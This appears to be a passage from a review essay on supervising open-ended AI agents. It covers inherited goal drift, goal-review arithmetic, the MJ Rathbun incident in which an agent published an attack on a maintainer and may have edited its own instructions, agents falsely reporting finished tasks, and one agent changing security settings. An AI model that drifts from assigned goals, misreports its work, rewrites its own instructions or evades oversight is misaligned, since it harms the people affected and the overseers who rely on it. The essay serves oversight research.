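Agents with more freedom don't necessarily choose more goals. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes six agents running on OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to a computer's files, programs and messaging accounts. Each agent had an email account and could run any command on its own virtual machine. By default, OpenClaw wakes an agent every 30 minutes to check whether anything needs doing, so an agent could write itself a list of goals and work through it. Over two weeks, the agents very rarely did this and usually asked for detailed instructions, even when told to act autonomously. The scheduler was faulty for part of the study,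 but the researchers saw no increase in initiative after repairing it. How readily an agent sets its own goals therefore seems to depend heavily on how people configure it.

### Continuing from a drifted history

Szeider also gave each finished history to all six models and asked them to rate their own experience from 1 (none) to 10 (comparable to a human's). Grok rated itself 1 when continuing from its own histories, but 9.3 on average when continuing from Claude Sonnet 4's. Apparently it had adopted the self-description in the text it was given.

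Agents can also inherit goal drift, a gradual departure from the goal they were given. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) studied this in a simulated stock-trading task introduced by Arike and colleagues (2025). The agents did not choose their goals. In the main experiment, the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of an agent's text) set the goal of maximising profit for a fictional hedge fund. News and messages from stakeholders then pushed the agents towards companies with low emissions, which in this simulation always meant giving up profit.

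The researchers measured drift at each step as:

drift = ½ − ½ × (*A* − *B*) / *T*

Here *A* is the money in stocks that fit the assigned goal, *B* is the money in stocks that don't, and *T* is the total budget. An agent that has invested its whole budget, with 30% in the wrong stocks, has a drift of 0.3.

GPT-4o-mini, the oldest and weakest model in the study, drifted over 30 steps. The others (GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.1, Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5) showed no drift apart from minor fluctuations. The researchers then gave these stronger models the record of a run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted, and had them continue it for ten steps. Qwen3 and the standard version of Gemini adopted the drift and generally made it worse. The versions of Gemini and Claude that reason before acting usually identified the right goal but struggled to return to it. Only GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1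 recovered consistently. Each model continued the run ten times, but always from the same drifted history, so the experiment doesn't show how often other drifted histories would have this effect.

A harder version shows why an overseer can't rely on the goal an agent states. The system prompt told the agent to minimise emissions for the first 32 steps and maximise profit after that. GPT-4o-mini ran the first 42 steps, and another model took over for the last ten. Most of the models that took over correctly identified profit as the current goal and put new money into profitable stocks, but they left the money already invested in green stocks where it was. Only GPT-5.1 consistently reduced its drift to zero.

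Suppose a fund holds $320 million in green stocks and receives $10 million each quarter. If the agent keeps those stocks and invests only the new money to maximise profit, $320 million of the fund's $420 million would still be in the wrong stocks after ten quarters, a drift of 0.76. The logged goal would be "maximise profit" throughout, and every new purchase would fit it, so an overseer would have to look at the whole portfolio to notice the problem.

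Some of this may be misunderstanding rather than drift. When the prompt did not explicitly say that the agent had to use its entire budget, including the stocks it already held, GPT-5-mini also struggled after taking over from GPT-4o-mini. A more explicit prompt fixed this. It made much less difference to the other models, so clearer wording is worth trying but can't be the only remedy.

Correcting the goal doesn't always work either. In another experiment, the researchers edited the system prompt after 15 steps to change the goal from profit to low emissions. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately, and Claude with reasoning mostly did too. Qwen3 and the standard version of Claude consistently kept pursuing the old goal. An overseer who rewrites a goal should check that the agent's behaviour also changes, especially if its context still contains a long history of pursuing the old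 one.

A quick test of whether a model obeys its system prompt is a poor substitute for that check. When a user message contradicted the system prompt, Qwen3 followed the system prompt more often than any other model outside the GPT-5 family, yet it was among the most likely to inherit drift. Menon and colleagues also tested models in a simulated emergency room and found that the effect of an inherited history depended strongly on the setting.

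### Storing the goal outside the model

One possible remedy is to keep the agent's commitments in a separate store and have ordinary code bring them up at every step. Arjmandi (2026), in *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes*, tested this on a game from ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzles whose rules the player has to discover. The agent never abandoned its plan when it had the store, but in the two runs without it where Arjmandi could measure this, the agent abandoned its plan at essentially every step.

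The design is sensible, but this contrast is weak evidence for it. To score the agent without the store, the software worked out what plan the full system would have made and checked whether the agent followed it. The agent didn't, but it had never been shown the plan. None of the project's 52 runs completed a level of any game, so it is also unclear whether following the plan would have helped.

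Storing a goal also helps little if its wording permits too much. *Taming OpenClaw* (2026) describes a user who reported a suspicious internet address and asked the agent to "completely eliminate" the risk as soon as possible, without confirmation. The agent inspected the computer's network connections, then began changing OpenClaw's own settings to require authentication and accept connections only from the same machine. These changes could also lock out a user working from elsewhere.

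The paper calls this intent drift and argues that checking steps one at a time misses it because each step looks justifiable. But the user had asked for complete elimination and waived confirmation, so the agent arguably did what the request allowed. Like LMA3's "serve a meal", the goal lacked a side constraint. An overseer who read the request before the agent started could have noticed this and listed the settings the agent was not to touch.

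### Did an agent rewrite its own instructions?

OpenClaw stores an agent's standing instructions in plain text files that the agent can edit. One of these, SOUL.md, describes the agent's personality. The documentation recommends using this file for things like tone, opinions and boundaries, not for a long security policy, and advises keeping track of versions.

An agent called MJ Rathbun may have made its own file more combative. Willison (2026) recounts that the agent offered a minor performance improvement to Matplotlib, a Python charting library, and that Scott Shambaugh, one of its maintainers, closed the request. A post of about 1,100 words attacking Shambaugh personally then appeared on the agent's blog.

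Some later accounts treat the rewriting as fact. daily.dev's *An AI Agent Blackmailed a Developer. Now What?* states that the agent had modified its guidelines and added instructions such as "Don't stand down". The claim goes back to a post on Shambaugh's blog, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), preserved by the AI Incident Database. The post includes a copy of the file and a statement from the person who ran the agent. That person came forward anonymously in mid-February, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*.

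The operator does not know when "Don't stand down" and a line about free speech were added to the file or changed. So the operator's statement doesn't establish who wrote them, and any estimate of how long they went unnoticed would be a guess.

Shambaugh gives evidence both for and against the agent having edited its own file. OpenClaw's default file includes an invitation for the agent to update it, many of the lines read like a language model's writing, and the operator claims to have given the agent very little guidance. On the other hand, "Your a scientific programming God!" looks like a person's spelling, and the file includes an instruction to inform the user of any change. Shambaugh puts the probability that the agent wrote the attack without direction at 75%, that the operator directed or approved it at 20%, and that a person pretended to be an agent at 5%. He doesn't divide the 75%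 between the operator having written the file and the agent having edited it, but he suspects a mixture.

The self-edit is therefore plausible but unproven. Outsiders have no activity logs beyond the agent's public actions on GitHub, the site that hosts Matplotlib's code, and nobody can verify the operator's account. A dated history of the file, stored where the agent couldn't change it, would probably have settled the matter. Shapira and colleagues tracked one agent's edits to its own files, so such a history is feasible. However, according to *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* (2026), even the logs can be altered in an ordinary installation.

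Reading the file beforehand might not have prevented the attack. It takes a couple of minutes to read, and Shambaugh is struck mainly by how ordinary it is. It calls for strong opinions and pushing back, but forbids being obnoxious or leaking private information. A reader might have expected some rude comments about code, but probably not a researched attack on a named person. *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* points out that such rules work only through the model's interpretation of them, and recommends permission checks, written in code, that run before the agent uses a tool. Such a check could have held any blog post for approval.

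The operator had also told the agent to blog frequently about its work, so that the operator could follow it without getting messages, but then left the blog unread. The operator says that nobody reviewed the attack before it appeared, and the agent kept running for another six days. Even if the claim about self-editing is wrong, nobody stepped in before the harm was done, although the record was in plain English on a public website.

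The operator also switched the agent between models from different companies, so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing. Each new model may have taken over a history that another model had written, much as in the experiments by Menon and colleagues. Nobody has shown that this contributed to the attack.

### How many harmful goals a reader would find

MJ Rathbun's operator had one agent to watch. Suppose a company runs a little over 1,000 agents, and each wakes every 30 minutes and writes down one goal. Together they write about 50,000 goals a day. Suppose also that one goal in 10,000 is harmful, or about five a day, and that a person recognises every harmful goal they read.

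If the company has someone read a random 1% of the goals, the probability of finding at least one of the five is:

1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 4.9%

At that rate the reader would find a harmful goal about once every 20 days, and the agents would produce about 100 harmful goals in that time. To have an even chance of finding at least one each day, the company would have to read about 13% of the goals, or 6,500 a day. For a 95% chance, it would have to read about 45%.

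A filter uses the same reading time much better. Suppose it flags 95% of harmful goals and 1% of harmless ones. Each day it flags 4.75 harmful goals on average, along with about 500 harmless ones. The proportion of alarms that are correct is:

(0.95 × 0.0001) / (0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.9999) ≈ 0.94%

| What the person reads | Goals read per day | Harmful goals found per day, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
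| A random 1% | 500 | 0.05 |
| Everything one filter flags | 505 | 4.75 |
| Only what two filters both flag, if their mistakes are unrelated | 9.5 | 4.5 |

More than 99% of the first filter's alarms are false, yet reading them finds 95 times as many harmful goals as reading the same number of goals at random. But the reader has to stay alert while going through about 100 harmless goals for every harmful one, and at one minute per goal, the 505 alarms take over eight hours.

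The second filter makes the job easy only if the two filters' mistakes are unrelated. Language models often share mistakes, as in *WorldBench*, where all three judges were too lenient. If both filters misread the same harmless goals, the second would not reduce the reader's work.

Real filters can also be much worse than this imaginary one. A filter with the same error rates as AutoRT's would flag about 6,100 harmless goals a day and miss nearly half of the harmful ones.

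If the agents act on their goals as soon as they write them, a person who reads the alarms at the end of the day can only repair any damage. The company could instead make agents wait for approval before acting on a flagged goal. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, this would interrupt each agent about once every two days, which most users could probably tolerate.

### What human reviewers overlook

People don't read 500 alarms with equal care. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, collect evidence that users who must repeatedly approve an agent's actions stop paying close attention, which is known as approval fatigue. They also describe a vicious circle in which people who leave more work to a machine lose the skills they need to supervise it. The assumption that a reader recognises every harmful goal is therefore certainly too generous, but we can't tell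 from this evidence by how much, because the position paper doesn't measure what proportion of harmful actions human reviewers catch.

In one of their examples, experienced software developers who supervise coding agents often treat an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. A clear plan can therefore make people less likely to check the agent's behaviour, which is the opposite of what an overseer wants from a readable goal.

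The shortcut is understandable given how much these agents write. In Szeider's experiment, an agent wrote an average of about 6,300 characters of responses per cycle. At that rate, an agent that woke every 30 minutes would write around 50,000 words a day, not counting its commands and their results, and reading them would take more than three hours. The written reasoning also may not reflect the agent's actual reasoning.

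Reading only the agent's summaries would be quicker but riskier. Shapira and colleagues found several cases in which an agent reported completing a task when the state of the computer showed otherwise. One agent claimed to have deleted confidential information that was still accessible. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had misreported its own work. An overseer should therefore check what an agent says it has done against the files, accounts or settings involved.

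### Tools that point to the decisions that matter

Nobody can check everything in a long run, so some researchers are building tools that pick out the decisions a person should look at. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes one for coding agents. The tool uses fixed rules to group the entries in an agent's log, so that each request appears with the actions and responses that followed, and it links every entry to its source. A language model then reads the organised log and lists the decisions that the user should verify, with the evidence for each.

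The researchers tested the tool in three ways. In one test, they removed requirements from a project's documentation and asked the model to find choices in the code that the remaining documentation didn't cover. In another, they changed what the code did without causing any existing test to fail. For example, a program that was supposed to accept only exact answers might now accept answers with a similar meaning. On this second test, all eight models scored the same or better with the tool on all three measures.

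The third test is the closest to ordinary supervision. For 100 real coding sessions, a model has to identify the decisions that need checking before it sees the user's later feedback. In one example, the agent's clean-up step risked deleting data that the user wanted to keep. On a scale from zero to one, the eight models averaged 0.42 with the original log and 0.47 with the tool, and seven of the eight improved. The gain is modest and the best score was only 0.52, so a user who checked only what the tool listed would still miss many important decisions.

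The scores may also overstate how well the models would do for safety purposes. Sun and colleagues based the positive cases on decisions that users later objected to, so the test can't include harmful decisions that nobody noticed, which are the ones an overseer most needs help with. The test also measures how well language models find the decisions, not whether the resulting list helps people.

A list of suspicious decisions could make people less careful with the rest of the log. Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that people are more likely to agree with an AI system's judgement if they see it before forming their own. To guard against this, an overseer could read a few randomly chosen stretches of the log and write down any concerns before looking at the tool's list. Any problems the overseer found that are not on the list would give a rough idea of how much the tool misses.

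## The Purpose framework: checking goals against what people want

A reader who notices a strange goal in a log still needs to know what people want before judging it. "Photograph the fruit in the cold store" could be good practice for a shop robot or a trespass, depending on what the shop's owner wants. In *A Formalisation of the Purpose Framework*, Baldassarre, Duro and colleagues (2024) propose a way to state such wishes once, so that they apply in places the robot has never seen and to goals nobody has thought of. They focus on open-ended robots because a robot that invents its own goals can spend a lot of time learning things its users don't need or don't want.

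### Sorting fruit at three levels

The top level of the framework describes human purposes and human goals. A human purpose is something a person wants from the robot wherever it works, such as sorting fruit into different containers. A domain is a particular setting, including the robot's own body. In each domain, the purpose becomes a concrete human goal. For example, the goal might be to put bananas in a basket and pineapples in a crate in one shop, but apples in a pot and pears on a plate in another.

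At the middle level, the robot has its own versions of these purposes. The latest version of the paper mostly calls them robot purposes but calls them desires in its conclusion. Some are needs, which designers build in, such as keeping the battery charged or collecting pictures of fruit. Others are missions, which the robot learns, such as sorting fruit. In the first shop, the robot turns its sorting mission into a robot goal, which describes what its sensors would detect if the bananas were in the basket and the pineapples in the crate.

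The third level is the domain itself, where the fruit actually is. A state-goal is the set of physical arrangements that would count as reaching a goal. In slightly simplified notation, the person's state-goal and the robot's are:

*Gₕ* = {*s* : *eₕ*(*s*) ∈ *Pₕ*} and *Gᵣ* = {*s* : *eᵣ*(*s*) ∈ *Pᵣ*}

Here *s* is a state of the shop, *e*(*s*) is how the person or the robot perceives and classifies that state, and *P* is the purpose, written as a set of outcomes. The robot is aligned with the person on this purpose if *Gₕ* = *Gᵣ*.

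Suppose the robot can't tell a plantain from a banana. Its logged goal, "bananas in the basket", matches the owner's word for word, but its state-goal includes baskets of plantains and the owner's doesn't. Comparing the wording would miss this. A reviewer would have to show the robot various arrangements, including tricky ones, and check whether it and the owner agree on which ones meet the goal.

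Comparing sets is not quite enough to check prohibitions. The framework gives each outcome a utility, a number for how desirable it is, and includes the outcome in a purpose whenever that number isn't zero. An outcome to avoid has a negative utility, so it belongs to the purpose too. A robot that sought exactly what its owner wanted to avoid would therefore have the same set as the owner and count as aligned. One of the reward functions in the paper has a similar flaw, since it gives a reward of 1 for any outcome in the set. Another uses the utility itself as the reward, so it would penalise the forbidden outcome. Missions keep the person's utilities if the robot has translated them correctly, so the main dangers are mistranslations and badly written needs. A reviewer should compare the signs of the utilities as well as the sets.

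### A robot heads for a forbidden room

Suppose the owner has told the fruit-sorting robot to stay out of the cold store, but its goal sampler proposes "photograph the fruit in the cold store". Baldassarre and colleagues don't discuss a case like this, but they divide the general problem into four parts, and a check is possible at each one.

| Part of the problem | How the robot could end up in the cold store | What a reviewer could check |
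|---|---|---|
| Learning the mission | It understood "stay out of the cold store" as "leave the fruit in the cold store alone" | The robot's own statement of the mission, before it sets any goals |
| Weighing purposes against each other | Its need for new pictures outweighs the prohibition | The utilities and priorities |
| Turning a purpose into a goal | It doesn't recognise the room behind the plastic curtain as the cold store | The goal, with the location marked on a map |
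| Learning to reach the goal | The goal is outside the cold store, but the shortest route goes through it | The planned route |

The weighing can go wrong even if the robot has understood everything. The framework allows the robot to multiply the utility of each purpose by its priority and add up the results. If entering the cold store has a utility of −1 and the prohibition has a priority of 5, that contributes −5. If the new pictures have a utility of 3 and a priority of 2, they contribute 6. The total is +1, so the robot goes in. The framework also allows a fixed ranking, in which the robot must satisfy its safety purposes before it considers any others. A ranking is better for a forbidden room, because no number of interesting pictures can then outweigh the prohibition.

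Baldassarre and colleagues illustrate the weighted version with a robot that has to visit a person by day and keep its battery charged. Visits have a priority of 10 and charging a priority of 2, so the robot risks running out of power. It also disturbs the person at night. After seeing what the robot does, the user lowers the priority of visits to 5 and gives night visits a negative utility. A log that showed the priorities beside each goal might have revealed the problem sooner.

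The goal record is most useful for the case in the third row of the table, where the proposed goal includes a place that a program can compare with a list of forbidden ones before the robot moves. It is least useful for the case in the fourth row, because "fetch a crate from the loading bay" doesn't specify the route. For simplicity, the framework covers only outcomes, not ongoing processes, so a check based on it would need a separate rule for what the robot does on the way.

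### What engineers have built

Baldassarre and colleagues contribute a set of definitions, and the trials in their scenario are hypothetical. PILLAR-Robots, the European project that funded the work, also plans working demonstrators, according to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects. *Focusing Robot Open-Ended Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes robots that use purposes to focus their learning on what users need, and reports "potential advantages" over existing open-ended methods.

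Cerdas-Vargas, Romero and Duro (2026), in *From Language to Drives*, built the step from a person's words to a robot's missions. One language model questions the user until the user confirms its description of the purpose. A second divides the description into missions. A third writes a drive for each mission, which is a formula that equals zero when the mission is complete and grows as the situation moves away from it. For a red apple that belongs on the right-hand side of a table, the drive is:

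drive = max(0, 0.5 − *x*)

Here *x* is the apple's position from left to right. A reviewer can see exactly what this formula requires and that it sets no upper limit on *x*. An apple that rolled off the right-hand edge would satisfy the simplified version printed in the paper.

The researchers wrote 45 vague requests for three tasks, such as "Sort the cylinders on the table". Conversation with the user brought the descriptions much closer to a reference text. These conversations took an average of 4.5 rounds, or three if the user also supplied a picture of the intended result. The researchers measured closeness by comparing vectors that represent the meaning of each text. This measure is a lenient test for safety, since two descriptions that differ only in "left" and "right" would probably still get a high score.

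Confirmed descriptions did not always lead to correct drives. For the hardest task, stacking cylinders by size, an expert judged the drives invalid in 6 of 15 cases. Cerdas-Vargas and colleagues attributed this mostly to ambiguity that remained in the descriptions. They also noticed that a clear description produced essentially the same drives on every run, while an ambiguous one often produced different drives. An easy way to test for an underspecified goal may therefore be to translate the description several times and ask the user again if the resulting drives disagree. This test would not catch a misunderstanding that the model repeats every time.

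The generated drives worked well on a robot that had to put a red cylinder in a box, and press a button if the cylinder was out of reach. Over ten runs of 50 trials each, the robot consistently succeeded within three or four steps, close to the practical minimum. But a person supplied the purpose, and the experiment didn't include a check on goals that the robot invented. The check that would stop a robot at the cold-store door is still only a design.

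### Correcting an agent through its goals

A reviewer who objects to a goal could also explain why. Baldassarre and colleagues mention that a robot could infer a mission by proposing goals and having a person approve or reject them. In *Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents*, Sigaud and colleagues develop a broader version of this idea. They start from research on children that distinguishes direct instruction, free play and guided play, in which a tutor intervenes in what the child is already exploring. They want agents to learn through guided play, from ordinary social interaction, including language.

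The shop owner, for example, might respond to the cold-store goal by suggesting "photograph the fruit on the counter", which would affect which goal the robot chooses. Or the owner might explain that a room with a red sign is closed, which would change what "any room" means in later goals. The owner could then use the goal stream to correct the robot as well as to inspect its goals, and one correction could cover many future goals.

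In the child studies that Sigaud and colleagues cite, free play comes before tutoring, so that children develop their own interests first. That order is fine for children playing with toys, but a robot needs some prohibitions before it starts to explore.

The agents of 2021 were also hard to teach. According to the paper's checklist, none of the three teachable agents it examines (IMAGINE, DECSTR and GANGSTR) can recognise that someone is trying to teach it, or work out from context what a tutor means. If the owner writes "not in there", such an agent can't tell whether that means never, not tonight, or not with muddy wheels. Language models can generate clarifying questions, as Cerdas-Vargas and colleagues' system does.

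Correcting an agent's goals also trains its goal sampler, so an overseer who teaches the agent this way still needs a separate filter whose results never reach the agent.

### Why an open-ended agent outruns its reader

To teach or check an agent, a person must understand what it is likely to do next. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML, that open-ended systems are unpredictable by definition. They use a definition from Hughes and colleagues (2024), in which a system is open-ended if the artefacts it produces are both novel and learnable to an observer.

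Let *Aᵤ* be the artefact that the system produces at time *u*, and let *Mₜ* be the knowledge of an observer who has seen everything up to time *t*. The loss *L*(*Mₜ*, *Aᵤ*) measures how badly that observer predicts that artefact, and E stands for the average. The system is novel if, for every *t* < *u*, there is a later time *v* such that:

E[*L*(*Mₜ*, *Aᵤ*)] < E[*L*(*Mₜ*, *Aᵥ*)]

In words, an observer who stops learning at time *t* will always meet later artefacts that are harder to predict than earlier ones. The system is learnable if, for every *t* < *u* < *v*:

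E[*L*(*Mₜ*, *Aᵥ*)] > E[*L*(*Mᵤ*, *Aᵥ*)]

An observer who has seen more of the history predicts a given later artefact better than one who stopped earlier.

Sheth and colleagues write about artefacts in general, so applying the conditions to goals is an inference. Suppose a reviewer stops reading a robot's goals on Monday and, from what they know by then, gives Tuesday's goal a probability of 1/2 and Friday's 1/16. If the loss is the number of times 1 must be halved to reach the probability, it rises from 1 to 4. A colleague who reads until Thursday gives Friday's goal a probability of 1/4, a loss of 2. That is better than the reviewer's loss for Friday's goal but worse than the reviewer's loss for Tuesday's. Learnability guarantees that reading more goals improves a reader's predictions, but not that it improves them enough to stay as accurate as before.

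Predicting a goal is also different from judging it safe. After a week of reading the robot's goals, the owner might be certain that it will propose the cold store again, but the room would still be forbidden. A surprising goal, such as arranging the apples by smell, might be harmless. Sheth and colleagues accept that their condition for alignment doesn't follow from novelty and learnability, because it needs some account of what people value.

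The Purpose framework defines the estimated risk of an artefact as the harm that an observer expects from it, and counts the artefact as safe if this risk is below a limit, ε. It then describes a failure in which an observer's estimate is below ε for one artefact but above it for a later one. This is a good argument against certifying an agent once and then leaving it alone. But a reviewer who checked every goal would stop the second one, because their own estimate would be above ε. The greater danger for such a reviewer is a goal with low estimated risk but high actual harm, and the formulas don't show how common those goals are.

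### Harmless goals that add up to an unwanted skill

A goal can also be harmless in itself and still contribute to something the owner would refuse. Suppose the cold store is locked and the shop robot practises the following goals over several weeks:

- "hang the keys on their hook"
- "unlock the display cabinet"
- "push the delivery door open"

A careful reviewer would approve each of them. By pursuing them, the robot learns to carry keys, turn one in a lock and open a heavy door, which may be all it needs to get into the cold store. A later goal, "photograph every kind of fruit in the shop", could lead it to combine these skills and enter the room, even though the goal doesn't mention it. This is plausible because goal-conditioned policies generalise. IMAGINE's agents learned to grow plants that none of their goals had mentioned.

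Sheth and colleagues similarly point out that the components of a system can interact in harmful ways even when each is well aligned. However, their measure of harm assesses one artefact at a time, so it can't represent a group of goals that is more harmful than its members are separately. Reviewing every group directly is impractical, since even IMAGINE's 328 sentences form about 5.8 million groups of three.

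Working backwards from the outcomes that people want to avoid would be more practical. An engineer could put a copy of the robot in a simulator, tell it to enter the locked cold store, and record how often it succeeds. Baldassarre and colleagues' framework already includes a competence score between 0 and 1 for each outcome, so the engineer could track this score for forbidden outcomes and investigate if it rises. Learning would have to be turned off during the test so that the robot doesn't get better at entering the store. The method covers only outcomes that someone has listed, but the list can be much shorter than the goal record.

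### What the remedies cost in exploration

Sheth and colleagues suggest remedies including layered review, limits on novelty and overseers that learn, but present them as research directions and don't test them. They also claim that speed, novelty and safety form an "impossible triangle", in which improving any two necessarily makes the third worse.

They don't prove this, and the results from IMAGINE suggest that how much a filter hurts performance depends on which goals it removes. Agents did no worse on the test goals when impossible goals were filtered out, but they did much worse when limited to their partner's sentences, which is about as strict as a novelty limit can be.

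Layered review restricts exploration least. Lightweight monitors screen every goal and pass the worrying ones to a more capable model or a person, so the agent loses only rejected goals and the time spent waiting. But if every layer judges each goal on its own, they will all approve the goals involving the keys, the cabinet and the door, so at least one layer should look at what the agent has learned to do.

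A novelty limit can restrict how much each goal differs from the last. This slows the agent down and gives reviewers time to catch up, but many small steps can still lead a long way. Restricting how far goals can be from a fixed set of approved ones prevents this, but would probably eventually leave the agent with nothing new to try. Both limits need a measure of distance based on consequences rather than wording, since "carry the apples to the counter" and "carry the apples to the cold store" are worded similarly but only one is forbidden. Sheth and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest measuring how close a goal is to a safety constraint as well as how much it differs from earlier goals.

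An overseer that learns is the remedy best suited to open-ended agents, because it can read goals as fast as the agent sets them. The log supplies all the data it needs to predict the next goal, but people still have to judge which goals are harmful. Without enough of these judgements, the overseer might treat familiar goals as safe, and approve the cold store because the robot proposes it every day. To detect this, people could write a fixed set of unacceptable goals and test the overseer on them after every update. A learning overseer would limit the agent's exploration only a little, as long as it didn't reject everything unfamiliar.

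Sheth and colleagues also suggest restricting what an agent can do in the real world while giving it more freedom in a sandbox, an isolated environment where mistakes do no outside damage. They cite FunSearch, a system that needed about a million iterations to discover a useful rule for packing items into bins. Reviewing them all at one minute each would take a person about eight years of full-time work, but no one needs to, because a bad candidate affects only simulated bins. A shop robot could likewise explore freely in simulation, with a strict check before it uses any new skill in the real shop. That check would have to cover the locked cold store, since a robot that learned to use keys in simulation could use them on a real door.
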